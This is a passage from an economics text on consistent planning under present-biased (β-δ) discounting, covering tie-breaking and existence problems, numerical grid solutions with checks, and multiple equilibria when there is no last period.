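The rule worked in the savings example because only self 0 came before the tie. Peleg and Yaari showed in 1973 that it can fail when two selves come before the tie. Gul and Pesendorfer give a version of Peleg and Yaari's example with four periods, β = 0.5, δ = 1 and utility equal to consumption.

1. Self 1 chooses a number γ between 0.4 and 0.8 and consumes 1 − γ.
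2. Self 2 either spends or saves. If it spends, it consumes 1 and leaves the next decision to self 3. If it saves, it consumes 0.4 and guarantees a consumption of 1 in each of the last two periods.
3. If self 2 has spent, self 3 chooses between consuming γ at once and waiting for 1 in period 4.

Self 3 values waiting at 0.5, so it is indifferent when γ = 0.5. The table shows what follows from each γ.

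| γ | Self 3's choice | Self 2: spend or save | Consumption in periods 1 to 4 | Value to self 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.5 | wait | 1.5 or 1.4, so spend | 1 − γ, 1, 0, 1 | 2 − γ |
| 0.5 | wait | 1.5 or 1.4, so spend | 0.5, 1, 0, 1 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | take γ | 1.25 or 1.4, so save | 0.5, 0.4, 1, 1 | 1.7 |
| above 0.5 | take γ | 1 + γ/2 or 1.4, so save | 1 − γ, 0.4, 1, 1 | 2.2 − γ |

(At γ = 0.8, self 2 is indifferent too, and by Strotz's rule it saves.)

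Strotz's rule breaks self 3's tie in favor of self 2, so self 3 waits. Self 1 then gets 1.6 from γ = 0.4 and 1.5 from γ = 0.5. As γ falls toward 0.5 from above, self 1's payoff rises toward 1.7 but never reaches it. Self 1 has no best choice, so the problem has no consistent plan.

If self 3 gets to decide, selves 1 and 2 would both rather it waited, since they value 1 in period 4 above 0.5 in period 3. But self 1 also wants self 2 to save, and self 2 saves only if it expects self 3 to take the smaller reward. Self 1 therefore wants self 3 to be ready to take the smaller reward, a choice self 1 considers bad, so that self 2 saves rather than letting self 3 choose.

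In this problem, breaking the tie the other way would give a solution, in which self 1 chooses γ = 0.5 and gets 1.7. But breaking ties that way fails in other problems. Suppose that self 2, instead of self 1, chooses γ between 0.4 and 0.6 and consumes that amount. Self 3 then faces the same choice between γ at once and 1 in period 4. Self 2 gets γ + 0.5 if self 3 waits and 1.5γ if it does not. If self 3 takes γ when indifferent, self 2's payoff approaches 1 as γ rises towards 0.5, but is only 0.75 at γ = 0.5. Self 2 therefore has a best choice only under Strotz's rule.

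Gul and Pesendorfer turn the example into a general theorem. It assumes that consumption in each period can be any number from 0 to 1 and that all the utility functions are continuous and increasing. It also assumes that near any consumption path there are two others that successive selves rank in opposite order. β-δ discounting satisfies this last condition whenever β differs from 1. Under these assumptions, if there are more than three periods, consistent planning gives no answer for some decision problems.

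The theorem shows that some long problems have no solution, not that most do. Gul and Pesendorfer point out that the proof relies on a rich collection of decision problems, which lets them construct one where two earlier selves want a tie broken differently. The cake-eating problem with power utility always has a solution, because its selves never face a tie. The proof also uses Strotz's tie-breaking rule, but they note that any other rule based only on past consumption leads to similar contradictions.

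### Letting the past break the tie

To remedy this, Peleg and Yaari looked for an equilibrium between the selves in which a self's choice can depend on the past, including which decisions earlier selves faced. Suppose self 1 can either choose γ (the first version of the problem) or leave that choice to self 2 (the second version). At γ = 0.5, self 3 can take the smaller reward if self 1 chose γ, and wait if self 2 did. Every self then has a best choice.

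But self 3 has the same options and preferences in both cases. If its choice could depend only on these, one of the earlier selves would have no best reply, whichever way self 3 broke the tie. Breaking the tie at random would not help, because self 2 has a best reply only if self 3 is certain to wait. This combined problem has a subgame-perfect equilibrium but no Markov equilibrium.

Goldman (1980), in *Consistent Plans*, proved that a subgame-perfect equilibrium exists in problems of this kind when the horizon is finite and preferences are continuous. Hellwig and Leininger (1987), in *On the existence of subgame-perfect equilibrium in infinite-action games of perfect information*, proved that a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which nobody randomizes exists in games where players move in turn and see all earlier moves. They assume that payoffs are continuous and that each player chooses from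 a compact set, which for amounts of money means a limited range that includes its end points. This set may depend on earlier choices, but it must change continuously with them.

Such proofs postpone breaking the ties. Working backward, the solver records every outcome that could follow from each state, instead of picking one. For γ = 0.5 in the first version, the record contains both the path in which self 2 spends and the path in which it saves. Self 1's best choice from the full record is γ = 0.5 with self 2 saving, worth 1.7. The solver then works forward and assigns to self 3 the choice that supports this outcome. Continuity ensures that the record includes the limits of the outcomes in it, so self 1 can now attain the values that it could only approach under Strotz's rule.

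The 1987 theorem allows strategies to depend on all the earlier states, even when only the current state affects the remaining choices and payoffs. The drawback is that a person may act differently in identical situations because of something that no longer matters. In *Markov-Perfect Equilibrium in Games of Perfect Information* (1988), Hellwig and Leininger explain why one might want to exclude this. A Markov strategy reflects the structure of the problem, and it meets the principle that a player should behave the same way in strategically equivalent situations, however they arose.

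Gul and Pesendorfer's more practical objection is that dependence on the past often makes both behavior and the ranking of decision problems discontinuous. Economists usually assume a continuous range of options so that they can use calculus, which often requires a continuous value function.

It may also seem odd for a person's later self to reward or punish an earlier one. Megiddo (2023), in *On "Indifference" and Backward Induction in Games with Perfect Information*, considers ties between different people, for whom this is more natural. He calls a choice friendly to another player if, among the choices that are best for the chooser, it is the best for that player. Strotz's rule makes every self friendly to the one before it. Megiddo's tit-for-tat player is friendly only to those who have been friendly first, which gives others a reason to be friendly without lowering the player's own payoff.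 In the combined problem, self 3 would have to do something similar and treat self 2 differently depending on who chose γ.

Asheim (1997), in *Individual and Collective Time-Consistency*, argues that subgame perfection is too weak a test for a single person's plan, because a person who can reconsider the whole plan may have no reason to keep to an equilibrium that serves them badly. He proposes a stricter test, within a framework that also covers renegotiation-proof agreements, which a group would not want to replace later. In the coupon example, if the week-1 self realizes that the week-3 self is indifferent, it is hard to see why that week-1 self should settle for the mediocre movie.

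### Changing the problem instead

The alternative to a more complicated tie-breaking rule is to alter the problem slightly so that ties do no harm. A small change in utilities is not enough. If self 3 got an extra 0.001 from taking γ, it would be indifferent at γ = 0.499 instead of 0.5, and self 1 would again have no best choice. A tiny change does remove a tie in games with a few fixed outcomes. Megiddo notes that such a change is harmless to the indifferent player but may have large effects on other players, whose reactions may then affect the indifferent player too.

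**Discrete amounts.** If γ must be a multiple of 0.01, Strotz's rule always gives an answer, and self 1 chooses γ = 0.51 for a value of 1.69. With steps of 0.001, it chooses 0.501 and gets 1.699. As the steps shrink, these solutions approach γ = 0.5 with self 2 saving, which does not obey Strotz's rule in the continuous problem. It is still an equilibrium outcome there, but only if self 3 breaks its tie against self 2.

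*Dynamic games with (almost) perfect information* (He and Sun, 2020) proves that equilibrium payoffs are upper hemicontinuous in a broad class of games. Roughly, if a sequence of games and their equilibrium payoffs both converge, the limiting payoffs are equilibrium payoffs of the limiting game.

Bernheim and Ray (1986), in *On the Existence of Markov-Consistent Plans Under Production Uncertainty*, note that Markov plans do not generally exist, but prove that in finite-horizon problems even a small amount of smooth uncertainty about output ensures that they do.

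In the savings example, suppose that self 0 has a stock of 90, and that a random gain or loss of up to 0.5, with all amounts equally likely, changes what self 1 inherits. Self 1 now has almost no chance of facing an exact tie, so it does not matter how self 1 would break one. For self 0, the jump in value at 54.2 becomes a steep but continuous rise between 53.7 and 54.7. Self 0 hands on about 54.7, so that self 1 will be thrifty even after the worst loss.

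The drawback is that the uncertainty has to be a believable part of the problem, and its form matters. In games with continuous options, adding chance moves can remove every equilibrium in which nobody randomizes. He and Sun give conditions under which such an equilibrium exists in games with chance moves where players take turns.

Caplin and Leahy (2006), in *The recursive approach to time inconsistency*, also work with uncertainty, but they object to treating the problem as a game. Economists solve most other dynamic problems recursively, as in ordinary dynamic programming, and switch to subgame perfection only when tastes change. Caplin and Leahy argue that economists should use the recursive method in this case too. They define a class of finite-horizon stochastic problems and prove that each has a recursively optimal strategy, which avoids choosing between the many equilibria of a game.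 But their proof covers only this class, and the result could not extend to every deterministic problem, because backward optimization with Strotz's rule fails in Peleg and Yaari's example.

**Self-control.** Gul and Pesendorfer propose replacing Strotz's preferences with a close approximation that is always continuous. In it, a later self can resist its own preference, but doing so carries a utility penalty of α times what it would give up, where α is a large number.

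When γ is above 0.5, resisting the smaller reward carries a penalty of α·(γ − 0.5), so the earlier selves value self 3's decision at 1 − α·(γ − 0.5) if self 3 resists and at γ if self 3 gives in. With α = 99, self 3 resists until γ reaches 0.505. As γ rises from 0.5 to 0.505, this value falls steeply from 1 to 0.505, but it never jumps. If the same penalty applies to every self, self 1 has a best choice, at a γ of about 0.502. As α increases, this choice moves closer to 0.5.

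Gul and Pesendorfer prove that for any Strotz preference over problems with finitely many consumption levels, there is a self-control preference that ranks all those problems identically. We therefore cannot distinguish the two models from any finite set of observed choices. But the person's motives differ between the models. In the self-control model, someone may give something up to remove an option they would not have chosen, only to avoid the effort of resisting it, whereas a pure Strotz planner never does this.

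### What to report when several plans survive

When there is a last period, several plans can survive the backward procedure only if some self is indifferent. Without a last period, there may be many equilibria even if no self is ever indifferent. *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011), by Lattimore and Hutter, includes an example with exactly two subgame-perfect policies. The two can differ in value, and the first player can choose between them by moving first. Lattimore and Hutter are surprised by how little work there is on how players would select an equilibrium, and they count this as another reason to use discount weights that cause no conflict between selves.

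A solver who wants to keep the person's actual weights can proceed as follows.

1. Record every tie, and solve the problem with each way of breaking it. If the action at the first date and everything that follows from it stay the same, report the plan and ignore the tie.
2. Discard any way of breaking a tie that leaves an earlier self without a best choice. In the savings example, this leaves only the thriftier choice.
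3. Check whether one of the remaining plans is at least as good as the others for every self in every state. Huang and Zhou (2017), in *Optimal Equilibria for Time-Inconsistent Stopping Problems in Continuous Time*, call such a solution an optimal equilibrium. They prove that one exists in the problems they study, where a person decides when to stop a random process, but describe it as a rare find in game theory. In the coupon example, waiting for the Depp movie passes this test. It is better for the selves in weeks 1 and 2 and makes no difference to the other two.
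4. If no plan passes, report the one that the deciding self likes best, together with the tie-breaking rule it needs. If the rule depends on past conduct, say so, because the plan is then not Markov. Give the value of the other plans as well. In Peleg and Yaari's example, self 1 gets 1.7 if self 3 takes the smaller reward when indifferent, but with γ = 0.5 it gets only 1.5 if self 3 waits.
5. Change the estimates slightly and solve again. If the Depp movie is worth 15.9 instead of 16, the only consistent plan is to go in week 1, and if it is worth 16.1, the only one is to wait for week 4. Nobody can measure their enjoyment of a movie that precisely, so the person should know that the advice depends on it.

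When the plan depends on a near-tie, a very small precommitment may change the plan. If the Depp movie is worth 15.9, the week-3 self prefers going at once by only 0.05. A penalty of 0.1 for using the coupon that week would make that self wait, and would raise the value of the week-1 self's plan from 3 to 7.95.

If no exact solution exists, the solver can report a plan that comes close and state how far it falls short. The plan should err on the side where the loss is small. Suppose that self 0 has a stock of 90 and isn't sure that self 1 will be thrifty at the tie. Handing on 0.01 more than the tie amount lowers self 0's utility by less than 0.0001, while handing on 0.01 less lowers it by about 0.06, equivalent to losing almost 6 percent of its current consumption.

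## Computing the plan on a grid and checking it

With random income and a borrowing limit, there is usually no formula for what each self will spend, so a computer has to approximate it. The program uses the same backward procedure as before, solving the problem at a limited number of wealth levels, called a grid, and estimating the values in between. Present bias makes the result more sensitive to small numerical errors than in ordinary dynamic programming.

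### The program

Suppose the self at date t has wealth x, consumes c and saves s = x − c, which can't be negative. Savings grow by a factor of R, and random income z arrives before the next self decides, so the next self has wealth R·s + z. Under β-δ discounting, W is the current self's valuation of its wealth, and V is the valuation that earlier selves need, which leaves out β.

1. Choose a grid of wealth levels and a grid of savings levels. Replace the distribution of income with a list of possible incomes and their probabilities.
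2. At the last date the person consumes everything, so V(x, T) = u(x).
3. Go back one date. For each savings level s, calculate EV(s), the average of V(R·s + z, t+1) over the listed incomes. R·s + z will usually fall between two grid points, so interpolate. For example, a quarter of the way from one point to the next, use three quarters of the first value plus one quarter of the second.
4. For each wealth level x, calculate u(x − s) + βδ·EV(s) for every s from zero to x. Record the s with the highest value. The policy function is then g(x, t) = x − s.
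5. With that s, set W(x, t) = u(x − s) + βδ·EV(s) and V(x, t) = u(x − s) + δ·EV(s).
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 back to the first date, passing back only V.

The search in step 4 has to cover the whole range of savings, because the objective may have several peaks, except that it can start at the savings level found for the next lower wealth. A richer self never needs to save less than a poorer one at the same date, because the same increase in saving reduces its current utility by less and brings the same gain later.

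W isn't needed for the solution, but it can be used to check it with little extra computation. W is the largest of many values that each change continuously with wealth, so it can't jump. If the computed W jumps, the program has probably stayed with one local maximum for too long. In the four-period example with a borrowing limit, the computed W jumps up by 0.02 at a wealth of 60 if the program follows the low-saving candidate until that candidate disappears there.

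The list of incomes should be long. If V jumps by 0.118 at some level of wealth and the list has only two equally likely incomes, EV will have two jumps of 0.059 instead of one smooth rise.

With 1,000 wealth levels, 1,000 savings levels and 50 incomes, each date takes 50,000 interpolations and about 500,000 comparisons. A 50-year problem takes 25 million comparisons with yearly periods and 625 million with 25 periods a year, which an ordinary computer can handle. The program has to store V only for the next date, and the policy functions for all 1,250 dates have 1.25 million entries. With general discount weights, it must also store a separate average utility for every later date, which raises the number of interpolations from about 60 million to 39 billion. A second asset with 1,000 possible levels would multiply the comparisons by a million.

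### Errors that the grid creates

A coarse grid can produce jumps in the computed plan that the exact plan does not have. In the cake-eating example with log utility and the weights 1, 0.5 and 0.5, the first self should spend half of any stock. The table shows what happens if all amounts must be multiples of 10.

| Stock | Exact first-period spending | Computed with steps of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 35 | 40 |
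| 80 | 40 | 30 |
| 90 | 45 | 40 |
| 100 | 50 | 50 |

The computed spending at date 0 falls from 40 to 30 as the stock rises from 70 to 80. On this grid, the self at date 1 spends 30 whether it inherits 40 or 50, so the self at date 0 gains by leaving 50 rather than 40.

Under present bias, a later self's rounding error matters more to earlier selves than to the self that makes it. With an inheritance of 50, the self at date 1 would like to spend 33.3 but can only spend 30 on this grid. The rounding lowers its utility by 0.014 units by its own weights and raises V by 0.077. With steps of 1, its loss falls to about a hundredth of that, but the error in V falls only to about an eighth. A small departure from a self's best choice hardly affects its own payoff, because the slope of that payoff is zero at the best choice. Earlier selves would prefer a different choice, so they gain or lose roughly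 in proportion to the departure. With a constant discount rate, the selves agree and this larger error does not arise.

The remedy is a fine grid, or a second search between the grid points around each local peak. Shorter periods also need a finer grid. If savings can change only in steps of 0.01 of a year's income, consumption over two weeks changes in the same steps, so the yearly rate of consumption changes in steps of 0.25.

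### The Euler equation as a test

Where the solution is smooth, spending at neighboring dates must satisfy the generalized Euler equation. Harris and Laibson derived it using a form of calculus that allows for kinks and jumps. Laibson's *Intertemporal Choice Theory* (2018) gives a shorter derivation for the smooth case. Let E[…] be the average over possible incomes and m the marginal propensity to consume, which is the fraction of a small addition to wealth that the next self would spend.

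First, moving a little from consumption to savings must leave the current self's payoff unchanged, so

u′(c_t) = βδR·E[V′(x_(t+1))].

Second, the next self has also made its best choice, so it values a little more wealth as much as a little more consumption. The slope of its own valuation is therefore W′ = u′(c_(t+1)).

Third, V and W differ only in the weight on the next self's own utility, so β·V = W − (1 − β)·u(c_(t+1)). An extra unit of wealth raises c_(t+1) by m, so taking slopes gives

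β·V′ = u′(c_(t+1)) − (1 − β)·m·u′(c_(t+1)) = [β·m + (1 − m)]·u′(c_(t+1)).

Substituting this into the first equation yields

u′(c_t) = R·E[(βδ·m + δ·(1 − m))·u′(c_(t+1))].

The effective discount factor is thus βδ times the fraction the next self would spend plus δ times the remainder. Laibson gives an example with log utility, β = 2/3 and δ = 0.99, in which each self spends 1.5 percent of its wealth. The effective factor is 0.985, so consumption stays constant at an interest rate of 1.5 percent. If the factor were always βδ = 0.66, constant consumption would require an interest rate of about 52 percent.

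In the cake-eating example with a stock of 100 and log utility, consumption is 50, 33.3 and 16.7 at dates 0, 1 and 2. The self at date 1 spends two thirds of any addition to its stock, so the factor between dates 0 and 1 is 0.5 × 2/3 + 1/3 = 2/3, and the equation holds because 1/50 = (2/3) × (1/33.3). The last self spends everything, so the factor between dates 1 and 2 is 0.5, and the equation holds again because 1/33.3 = 0.5 × (1/16.7). The precommitted plan of 50, 25 and 25 does not satisfy the equation between dates 0 and 1, because (2/3) × (1/25) is about 0.027, while 1/50 is 0.02.

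This example can also be used to test formulas from other sources. *Advanced Consumption Models*, an online course page with code, swaps β and δ, and its final Euler formula has consumption at the same date on both sides. For the first self in the example, that formula would require 1/50 to equal 0.75/50.

To test a computed solution, the solver finds the c_t that would satisfy the equation and compares it with the recorded c_t. If the person spends all their wealth, the left side may exceed the right, because the borrowing limit prevents them from spending more. When wealth and savings share a grid and earn no interest, each extra step of wealth usually goes entirely to consumption or entirely to savings, so the slope m appears to be 1 or 0 when measured over one step. Measuring it over ten or twenty steps gives a better estimate.

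The Euler equation cannot replace the search over all choices, because it compares only nearby choices and assumes that the next self's spending doesn't jump between them. It can hold at a local maximum that is not the best choice. It can also fail for a correct plan, as in the four-period example with a stock of 90. There, self 0 does best to spend 35.8 and hand on exactly the amount at which self 1 becomes thrifty. Just above that amount, self 1 would spend half of any addition, so the effective factor is 0.75. The equation then gives spending of 32.1/0.75 = 42.8 for self 0, which would leave too little to make self 1 thrifty.

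### How the period length changes the answer

Laibson and Maxted used a program of this kind to test how much the solution depends on the length of a period. In their baseline, income averages 1 a year, and independent, normally distributed shocks to wealth have a yearly standard deviation of 1/3. The shocks represent events such as medical bills and broken appliances as well as changes in income. Savings earn no interest, utility is logarithmic and δ is 0.95 a year. The person can't borrow, but a bad shock can push wealth below zero, so they can declare bankruptcy, which gives them the utility of consuming a tenth of average income forever.

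To shorten the period to a fraction Δ of a year, they multiply income by Δ and the standard deviation of the shocks by √Δ. They raise R and δ to the power Δ, and calculate the utility of consuming c as Δ·u(c/Δ). β stays the same because it applies to everything after the current period, however long that period is. A shorter period therefore changes the person's preferences as well as the precision of the calculation. With yearly periods, consumption six months away counts as present and gets full weight, while with weekly periods β = 0.5 halves its weight.

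Irregularities such as the 40 percent drop in spending after a one-penny windfall fade as periods get shorter. Laibson and Maxted measured how quickly this happens by comparing each spending rule with the smooth rule in the continuous-time limit, over wealth up to 20 times average yearly income. The table gives the square root of the average squared difference between the two rules, as a percentage of average yearly income.

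| Period | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 9 | 56 | 159 |
| 1/5 year | 2 | 22 | 279 |
| 1/10 year | 1 | 7 | 197 |
| 1/25 year (about two weeks) | 1 | 3 | 90 |
| 1/50 year (about a week) | 1 | 2 | 20 |

Without present bias, the period length hardly matters. With β = 0.5, shortening the period below about two weeks changes the solution little. With β = 0.3, shortening the period from a year to a fifth of a year widens the gap, and the gap is 90 percent even at two weeks.

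The two-week threshold also depends on the other parameters. With β = 0.5 but shocks half as large, the gap is 48 percent at two weeks and 4 percent at one week. With θ = 0.75 instead of 1, it is 55 percent at two weeks and 10 percent at one, while with θ = 2 it is only 6 percent even with yearly periods. If bankruptcy gives as much utility as consuming the whole average income, the gap is 24 percent at two weeks and 17 percent at one. Two weeks is a sensible period length to start with, but shorter periods should be tested in each new problem.

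The result relies on shocks in every period that become larger, relative to the amount each self controls, as the periods get shorter. When Laibson and Maxted instead made the shocks shrink in proportion to Δ, spending remained irregular when periods were short. They also constructed an equilibrium for a cake-eating problem with β = 0.4, no shocks and no last period. With yearly periods, the fraction of wealth the person spends moves back and forth between about 8 and 16 percent as wealth rises. An equilibrium of this form exists however short the periods are.

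Even with shocks, they expect jumps at high enough wealth, because a shock of fixed size matters less to a richer person. With a high interest rate (R = 1.07, so that δR was above 1), the spending rules almost never settled down as the calculation moved further back from the last date. The person tended to accumulate wealth, so errors at the top of the grid spread to lower wealth levels. Shorter periods widened the range of wealth over which the rules did settle.

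Laibson and Maxted's study is still a working paper, dated 2023 on Laibson's website. Maxted's *Present Bias Unconstrained* (*Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2025) uses the continuous-time limit that the study supports to add risky and illiquid assets and costly borrowing. It assumes that the person never runs into a hard borrowing limit. In slides discussing Maxted's work, Choukhmane (2024) says most applications still assume naive people and a last period because that model is simple. He describes the sophisticated version with a last period as having discontinuous policy functions and "no robust predictions".

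### What the usual remedies cost

**Setting β close to 1** means modeling a less biased person. In the log example, raising β from 0.5 to 0.85 lowers first-period spending from 50 to 37, while someone without present bias would spend 33.3. The change removes more than three quarters of the overspending the model is supposed to explain. The higher value is reasonable only if separate evidence supports it.

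Adding noise also changes the problem, because people save more when they face more risk, and it may not be enough. In the yearly model with β = 0.5, doubling the standard deviation of the shocks to two thirds of average income still leaves a gap of 23 percent. The shape of the noise matters as well. Drawing the shocks from a uniform distribution instead of a normal one, while keeping the baseline standard deviation, raises the gap from 56 to 71 percent.

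Naive beliefs are easy to compute. The solver first finds V for the present bias that the person expects in later selves, then uses the true β for the current choice. If the person expects no bias, the spending rule is usually smooth, but it can still be wrong. Laibson and Maxted found a gap of 58 percent for fully naive people with yearly periods, slightly larger than the gap for sophisticated people, and a gap of 2 percent with two-week periods. This method also doesn't find a consistent plan, since later selves will abandon the plan a naive person makes. Where Groneck and colleagues found little difference between naive and sophisticated spending, the naive rule may serve as a rough check on spending amounts, but not on how much the person would pay for commitment.

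Two-period models avoid the jumps, but only because they leave out what makes consistent planning different, since naive and sophisticated agents act the same way at the last two dates.

Shortening the period is the best of these options when the bias concerns immediate rewards and shocks arrive often. It is unsuitable when the period reflects a real constraint. For example, someone who chooses a pension contribution once a year controls a whole year's saving, and dividing the year into weeks would give them decisions they do not have.

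### A checklist

For each check, the solver should compare the first action, the later spending rules and the value to the deciding self. If the first action changes enough to matter to the person, the solver should report the range of answers instead of a single number.

1. **Test one-step deviations.** Take a sample of dates and wealth levels, including points between grid points and on both sides of every jump. Change one self's choice, follow the recorded policies of the later selves, and add up the average utilities using that self's own weights. No deviation should raise the total by more than the numerical error. Calculate the total directly from the utilities, without using V, so that the test will catch mistakes such as passing back W. Under log utility, a gain of 0.001 is worth about 0.1 percent of current consumption.

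2. **Use a finer grid.** Halve the steps for wealth and savings and double the number of incomes, one change at a time. Check V as well as the choices, since a later self's small error may matter more to earlier selves. A jump that shrinks away as the steps get finer comes from the grid, while one that settles at a particular wealth is probably part of the solution. In the four-period example, a program with steps of 1 makes self 1 thrifty from a wealth of 53, and self 0 hands on 53 from a stock of 90. Both amounts approach 54.2 as the steps shrink.

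3. **Shorten the period.** Rescale income, shocks, interest, δ and utility together, keep β fixed, and compare yearly rates of spending. Shorten it several times, because the first reduction may make the irregularities worse, as it did with β = 0.3.

4. **Move the last period.** If T is only a convenience, add one period, then several years, and also change what the last self receives. Laibson and Maxted, for example, give it the value of consuming average income forever instead of having it consume everything. Adding a single period can reveal a plan that alternates between odd and even horizons, as in Sarver's task with a deadline. In the runs where Laibson and Maxted's rules kept cycling with δR below 1, the changes were slight and affected only a few grid points. But if T is a real deadline, the plan should depend on it, and only uncertainty about the date is a reason to vary it.

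5. **Break ties differently.** Exact ties are rare on a computer, where rounding or the order of the search often decides between nearly equal choices. Treat choices as tied if their values differ by less than the numerical error, then solve once with the lowest tied savings level and once with the highest. If the results differ, solve again with the choice that the previous self prefers, and check the new plan for one-step deviations.

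## Horizons with no last period

The backward procedure starts from the last self, whose choice does not depend on anyone else's. Many problems have no last self. A family may expect to go on indefinitely, and a national savings fund has no closing date. Each self's best choice then depends on the next self's, which depends on the one after that, so the planner cannot settle any self's choice first.

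There are two substitutes for the missing starting point. The solver can impose a last period T, move it further and further away, and see whether the first self's choice settles down. Alternatively, the solver can look for a policy function that is a best reply to itself. If the weights depend only on delay and the options only on the state, two selves with the same state face the same problem at any date, so one rule g may serve them all. Under β-δ discounting, with savings that grow by a factor of R each period, the rule has to satisfy

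g(x) = the spending c that maximizes u(c) + βδ·V(R·(x − c))

V(x) = u(g(x)) + δ·V(R·(x − g(x)))

These are the two equations of the backward procedure without the dates. When there is a last period, the procedure computes the next self's V before finding g. Without a last period, V and g depend on each other, and a pair that satisfies both equations is a Markov equilibrium.

### The log case

With log utility, a self with n periods after it spends 1/(1 + A) of its wealth, where A is the sum of the weights it places on those periods. Under β-δ discounting, A = βδ·(1 − δⁿ)/(1 − δ). The table shows the resulting fraction for δ = 0.95.

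| Periods still to come | Spending with β = 0.7 | Spending with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.1% | 51.3% |
| 10 | 15.8% | 11.6% |
| 20 | 10.5% | 7.6% |
| 50 | 7.5% | 5.4% |
| 100 | 7.0% | 5.0% |

As n grows, δⁿ goes to zero and the fraction approaches (1 − δ)/(1 − δ + βδ), which is 7.0 percent for β = 0.7 and 5 percent for β = 1.

The other method gives the same answer. Suppose every later self spends a fixed fraction m of its wealth. Consumption at each later date is then proportional to the amount y that the current self saves, so the value of saving y is ln y/(1 − δ) plus a constant that depends on m and R. The current self maximizes ln(x − y) + [βδ/(1 − δ)]·ln y, so it saves βδ/(1 − δ) = 13.3 times as much as it spends, which means spending 7.0 percent of its wealth. This choice does not depend on m, so 7.0 percent is the best reply to every rule of this type and the only fixed fraction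 that is a best reply to itself. The calculation does not show whether other types of rule also work.

A naive agent spends the same fraction, as with a fixed stock. Borissov and colleagues show that someone with a constant discount factor of βδ/(1 − δ + βδ), here 0.930, does too. Wealth therefore grows if 0.930·R is above 1, so the interest rate must be above 7.5 percent. In general, wealth grows if R is above 1 + (1 − δ)/(βδ).

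### Saving across generations

Economists first studied this kind of problem with generations in place of selves. In *On second-best national saving and game-equilibrium growth*, Phelps and Pollak (1968) modeled successive generations, each deciding how much of the nation's capital to consume. No generation can bind its descendants, so each takes their saving as given. Phelps and Pollak called the case β = 1 perfect altruism. As *Perfect and total altruism* (2008) explains, each generation then weighs its own consumption against the next generation's just as it weighs the consumption of any two successive future generations.

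Suppose that one generation could choose a single fraction m for itself and all its successors. With log utility, its payoff would be

[1 + βδ/(1 − δ)]·ln m + [βδ/(1 − δ)²]·ln(1 − m)

plus terms without m. For β = 0.7 and δ = 0.95 this is 14.3·ln m + 266·ln(1 − m), which is highest at 5.1 percent. Every generation would prefer this to the equilibrium fraction of 7.0 percent, and the gain to each is equivalent to about 6 percent more consumption for itself and all later generations. But no generation has a reason to cut its own spending alone, because 7.0 percent is its best choice whatever fraction its successors spend.

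### Why there may be several equilibria

With a constant discount rate, a standard argument shows that an endless problem has only one value function. The solver guesses a value function V, finds the best choice at each state, and uses it to calculate a new V. If two guesses differ by at most 1 at every state, the new functions differ by at most the discount factor δ, which is less than 1. Repeating this update, called a contraction, therefore makes all guesses converge to the same function.

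Under β-δ discounting the update is not a contraction, as this example shows. A person owns a tree whose fruit gives 10 units of utility a year. In any year they can instead fell the tree and sell the timber for a treat worth 100 units, which ends the supply of fruit. Let β = 0.7 and δ = 0.95, so next year's utility has a weight of 0.665.

- If all later selves will keep the tree, keeping it is worth 10 + 0.665 × 10/0.05 = 143, so the current self keeps it.
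- If next year's self will fell the tree, keeping it this year is worth 10 + 0.665 × 100 = 76.5, so the current self fells it now.

Both "always keep" and "always fell" are Markov equilibria, and this does not depend on ties or carefully chosen numbers. They coexist whenever a year's fruit is worth between 7.0 and 33.5 percent of the timber. These limits are (1 − δ)/(1 − δ + βδ) and 1 − βδ, and both equal 5 percent when β = 1.

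Suppose the solver guesses the value V of a standing tree. The current self keeps the tree if 10 + 0.665·V is at least 100, so V must be at least 135.3. If the guess is 136, the self keeps the tree and the new value is 10 + 0.95 × 136 = 139.2. If the guess is 135, the self fells it and the new value is 100. One update has widened the gap from 1 to 39.2. With further updates, the higher value converges to 200 and the lower one stays at 100.

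The gap comes from the relation between V and the current self's own valuation W, which Balbus, Reffett and Woźny (2022), in *Time-consistent equilibria in dynamic models with recursive payoffs and behavioral discounting*, use to combine the two equilibrium conditions into one:

V(x) = [W(x) − (1 − β)·u(g(x))]/β

A small change in the guess changes W only a little, but it can switch the chosen action and make u(g(x)) jump. In the tree example, the change in W accounts for only 0.6 of the gap of 39.2. When β = 1, the term with u(g(x)) disappears and the usual argument applies. *Solving the Neoclassical Growth Model with Quasi-Geometric Discounting* (Maliar and Maliar, 2005) reports that methods that repeatedly update the value function fail to converge in the standard growth model because the model has multiple solutions.

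Multiplicity requires a link between periods, such as the tree or a stock of savings. Suppose instead that the person faces the same choice every period and nothing carries over. Let b be the highest utility available in a period, and let v be the lowest value of V in any equilibrium, which is finite if utility has a lower bound. Each self can take b and get at least b + βδv. If its equilibrium action gives u and leads to a later value V′, then u + βδV′ must be at least b + βδv. Since V′ is at least v, it follows that

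V = (u + βδV′) + (1 − β)·δV′ ≥ b + βδv + (1 − β)·δv = b + δv

This applies to the lowest V too, so v is at least b/(1 − δ), the value of taking b forever. The person therefore takes the best action every period in every equilibrium, even if strategies depend on past actions. The last step requires β to be at most 1. The same conclusion holds for hyperbolic weights, and for any other weights under which the discount rate never rises with delay.

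### When distant deadlines do not help

Moving the last period T further away selects an equilibrium in the tree example, but which one depends on the value given to a standing tree at T. If a standing tree is worth only that year's fruit to the last self, the last self fells it. The previous self then fells it too, and so on back to the first self, who gets 100 instead of 143 however distant T is. If the modeler gives the last self 200 units for a standing tree, to represent the fruit it would bear forever, every self keeps it.

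In other problems, such as Sarver's task with a deadline, the first self's choice never converges. Suppose the effort of a repair causes 100 units of disutility, and each year without the repair causes 10. By the same arithmetic as before, the discounted disutility of waiting is 76.5 if next year's self will do the repair and 143 if nobody ever will. A self waits if the next self will do the repair and does it now if no later self will, so neither "always repair" nor "never repair" is an equilibrium.

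But the selves can base their choices on the date. A self would rather wait nine years for the repair, at a cost of 98.9, than do it now, but it would not wait ten years, at a cost of 101.1. It is therefore an equilibrium for the self in every tenth year to do the repair if it is still undone, and for the other selves to wait. There are ten such equilibria, one for each possible first year. If the person must do the repair by year T, the selves at T − 10, T − 20 and so on will do it if it is still undone, so the first self's choice repeats in a ten-year cycle as T increases. In the only stationary equilibrium, each self does the repair with a probability of 8.4 percent.

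Nutz and Zhang (2019), in *Conditional Optimal Stopping*, found similar behavior in a problem where the inconsistency has a different source. A person decides when to stop and counts only the outcomes in which they are still alive. The equilibrium is essentially unique if there is a last period, but there may be several if there isn't, and in one stationary example without a last period, every equilibrium depends on the calendar date.

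### Saving rules with steps
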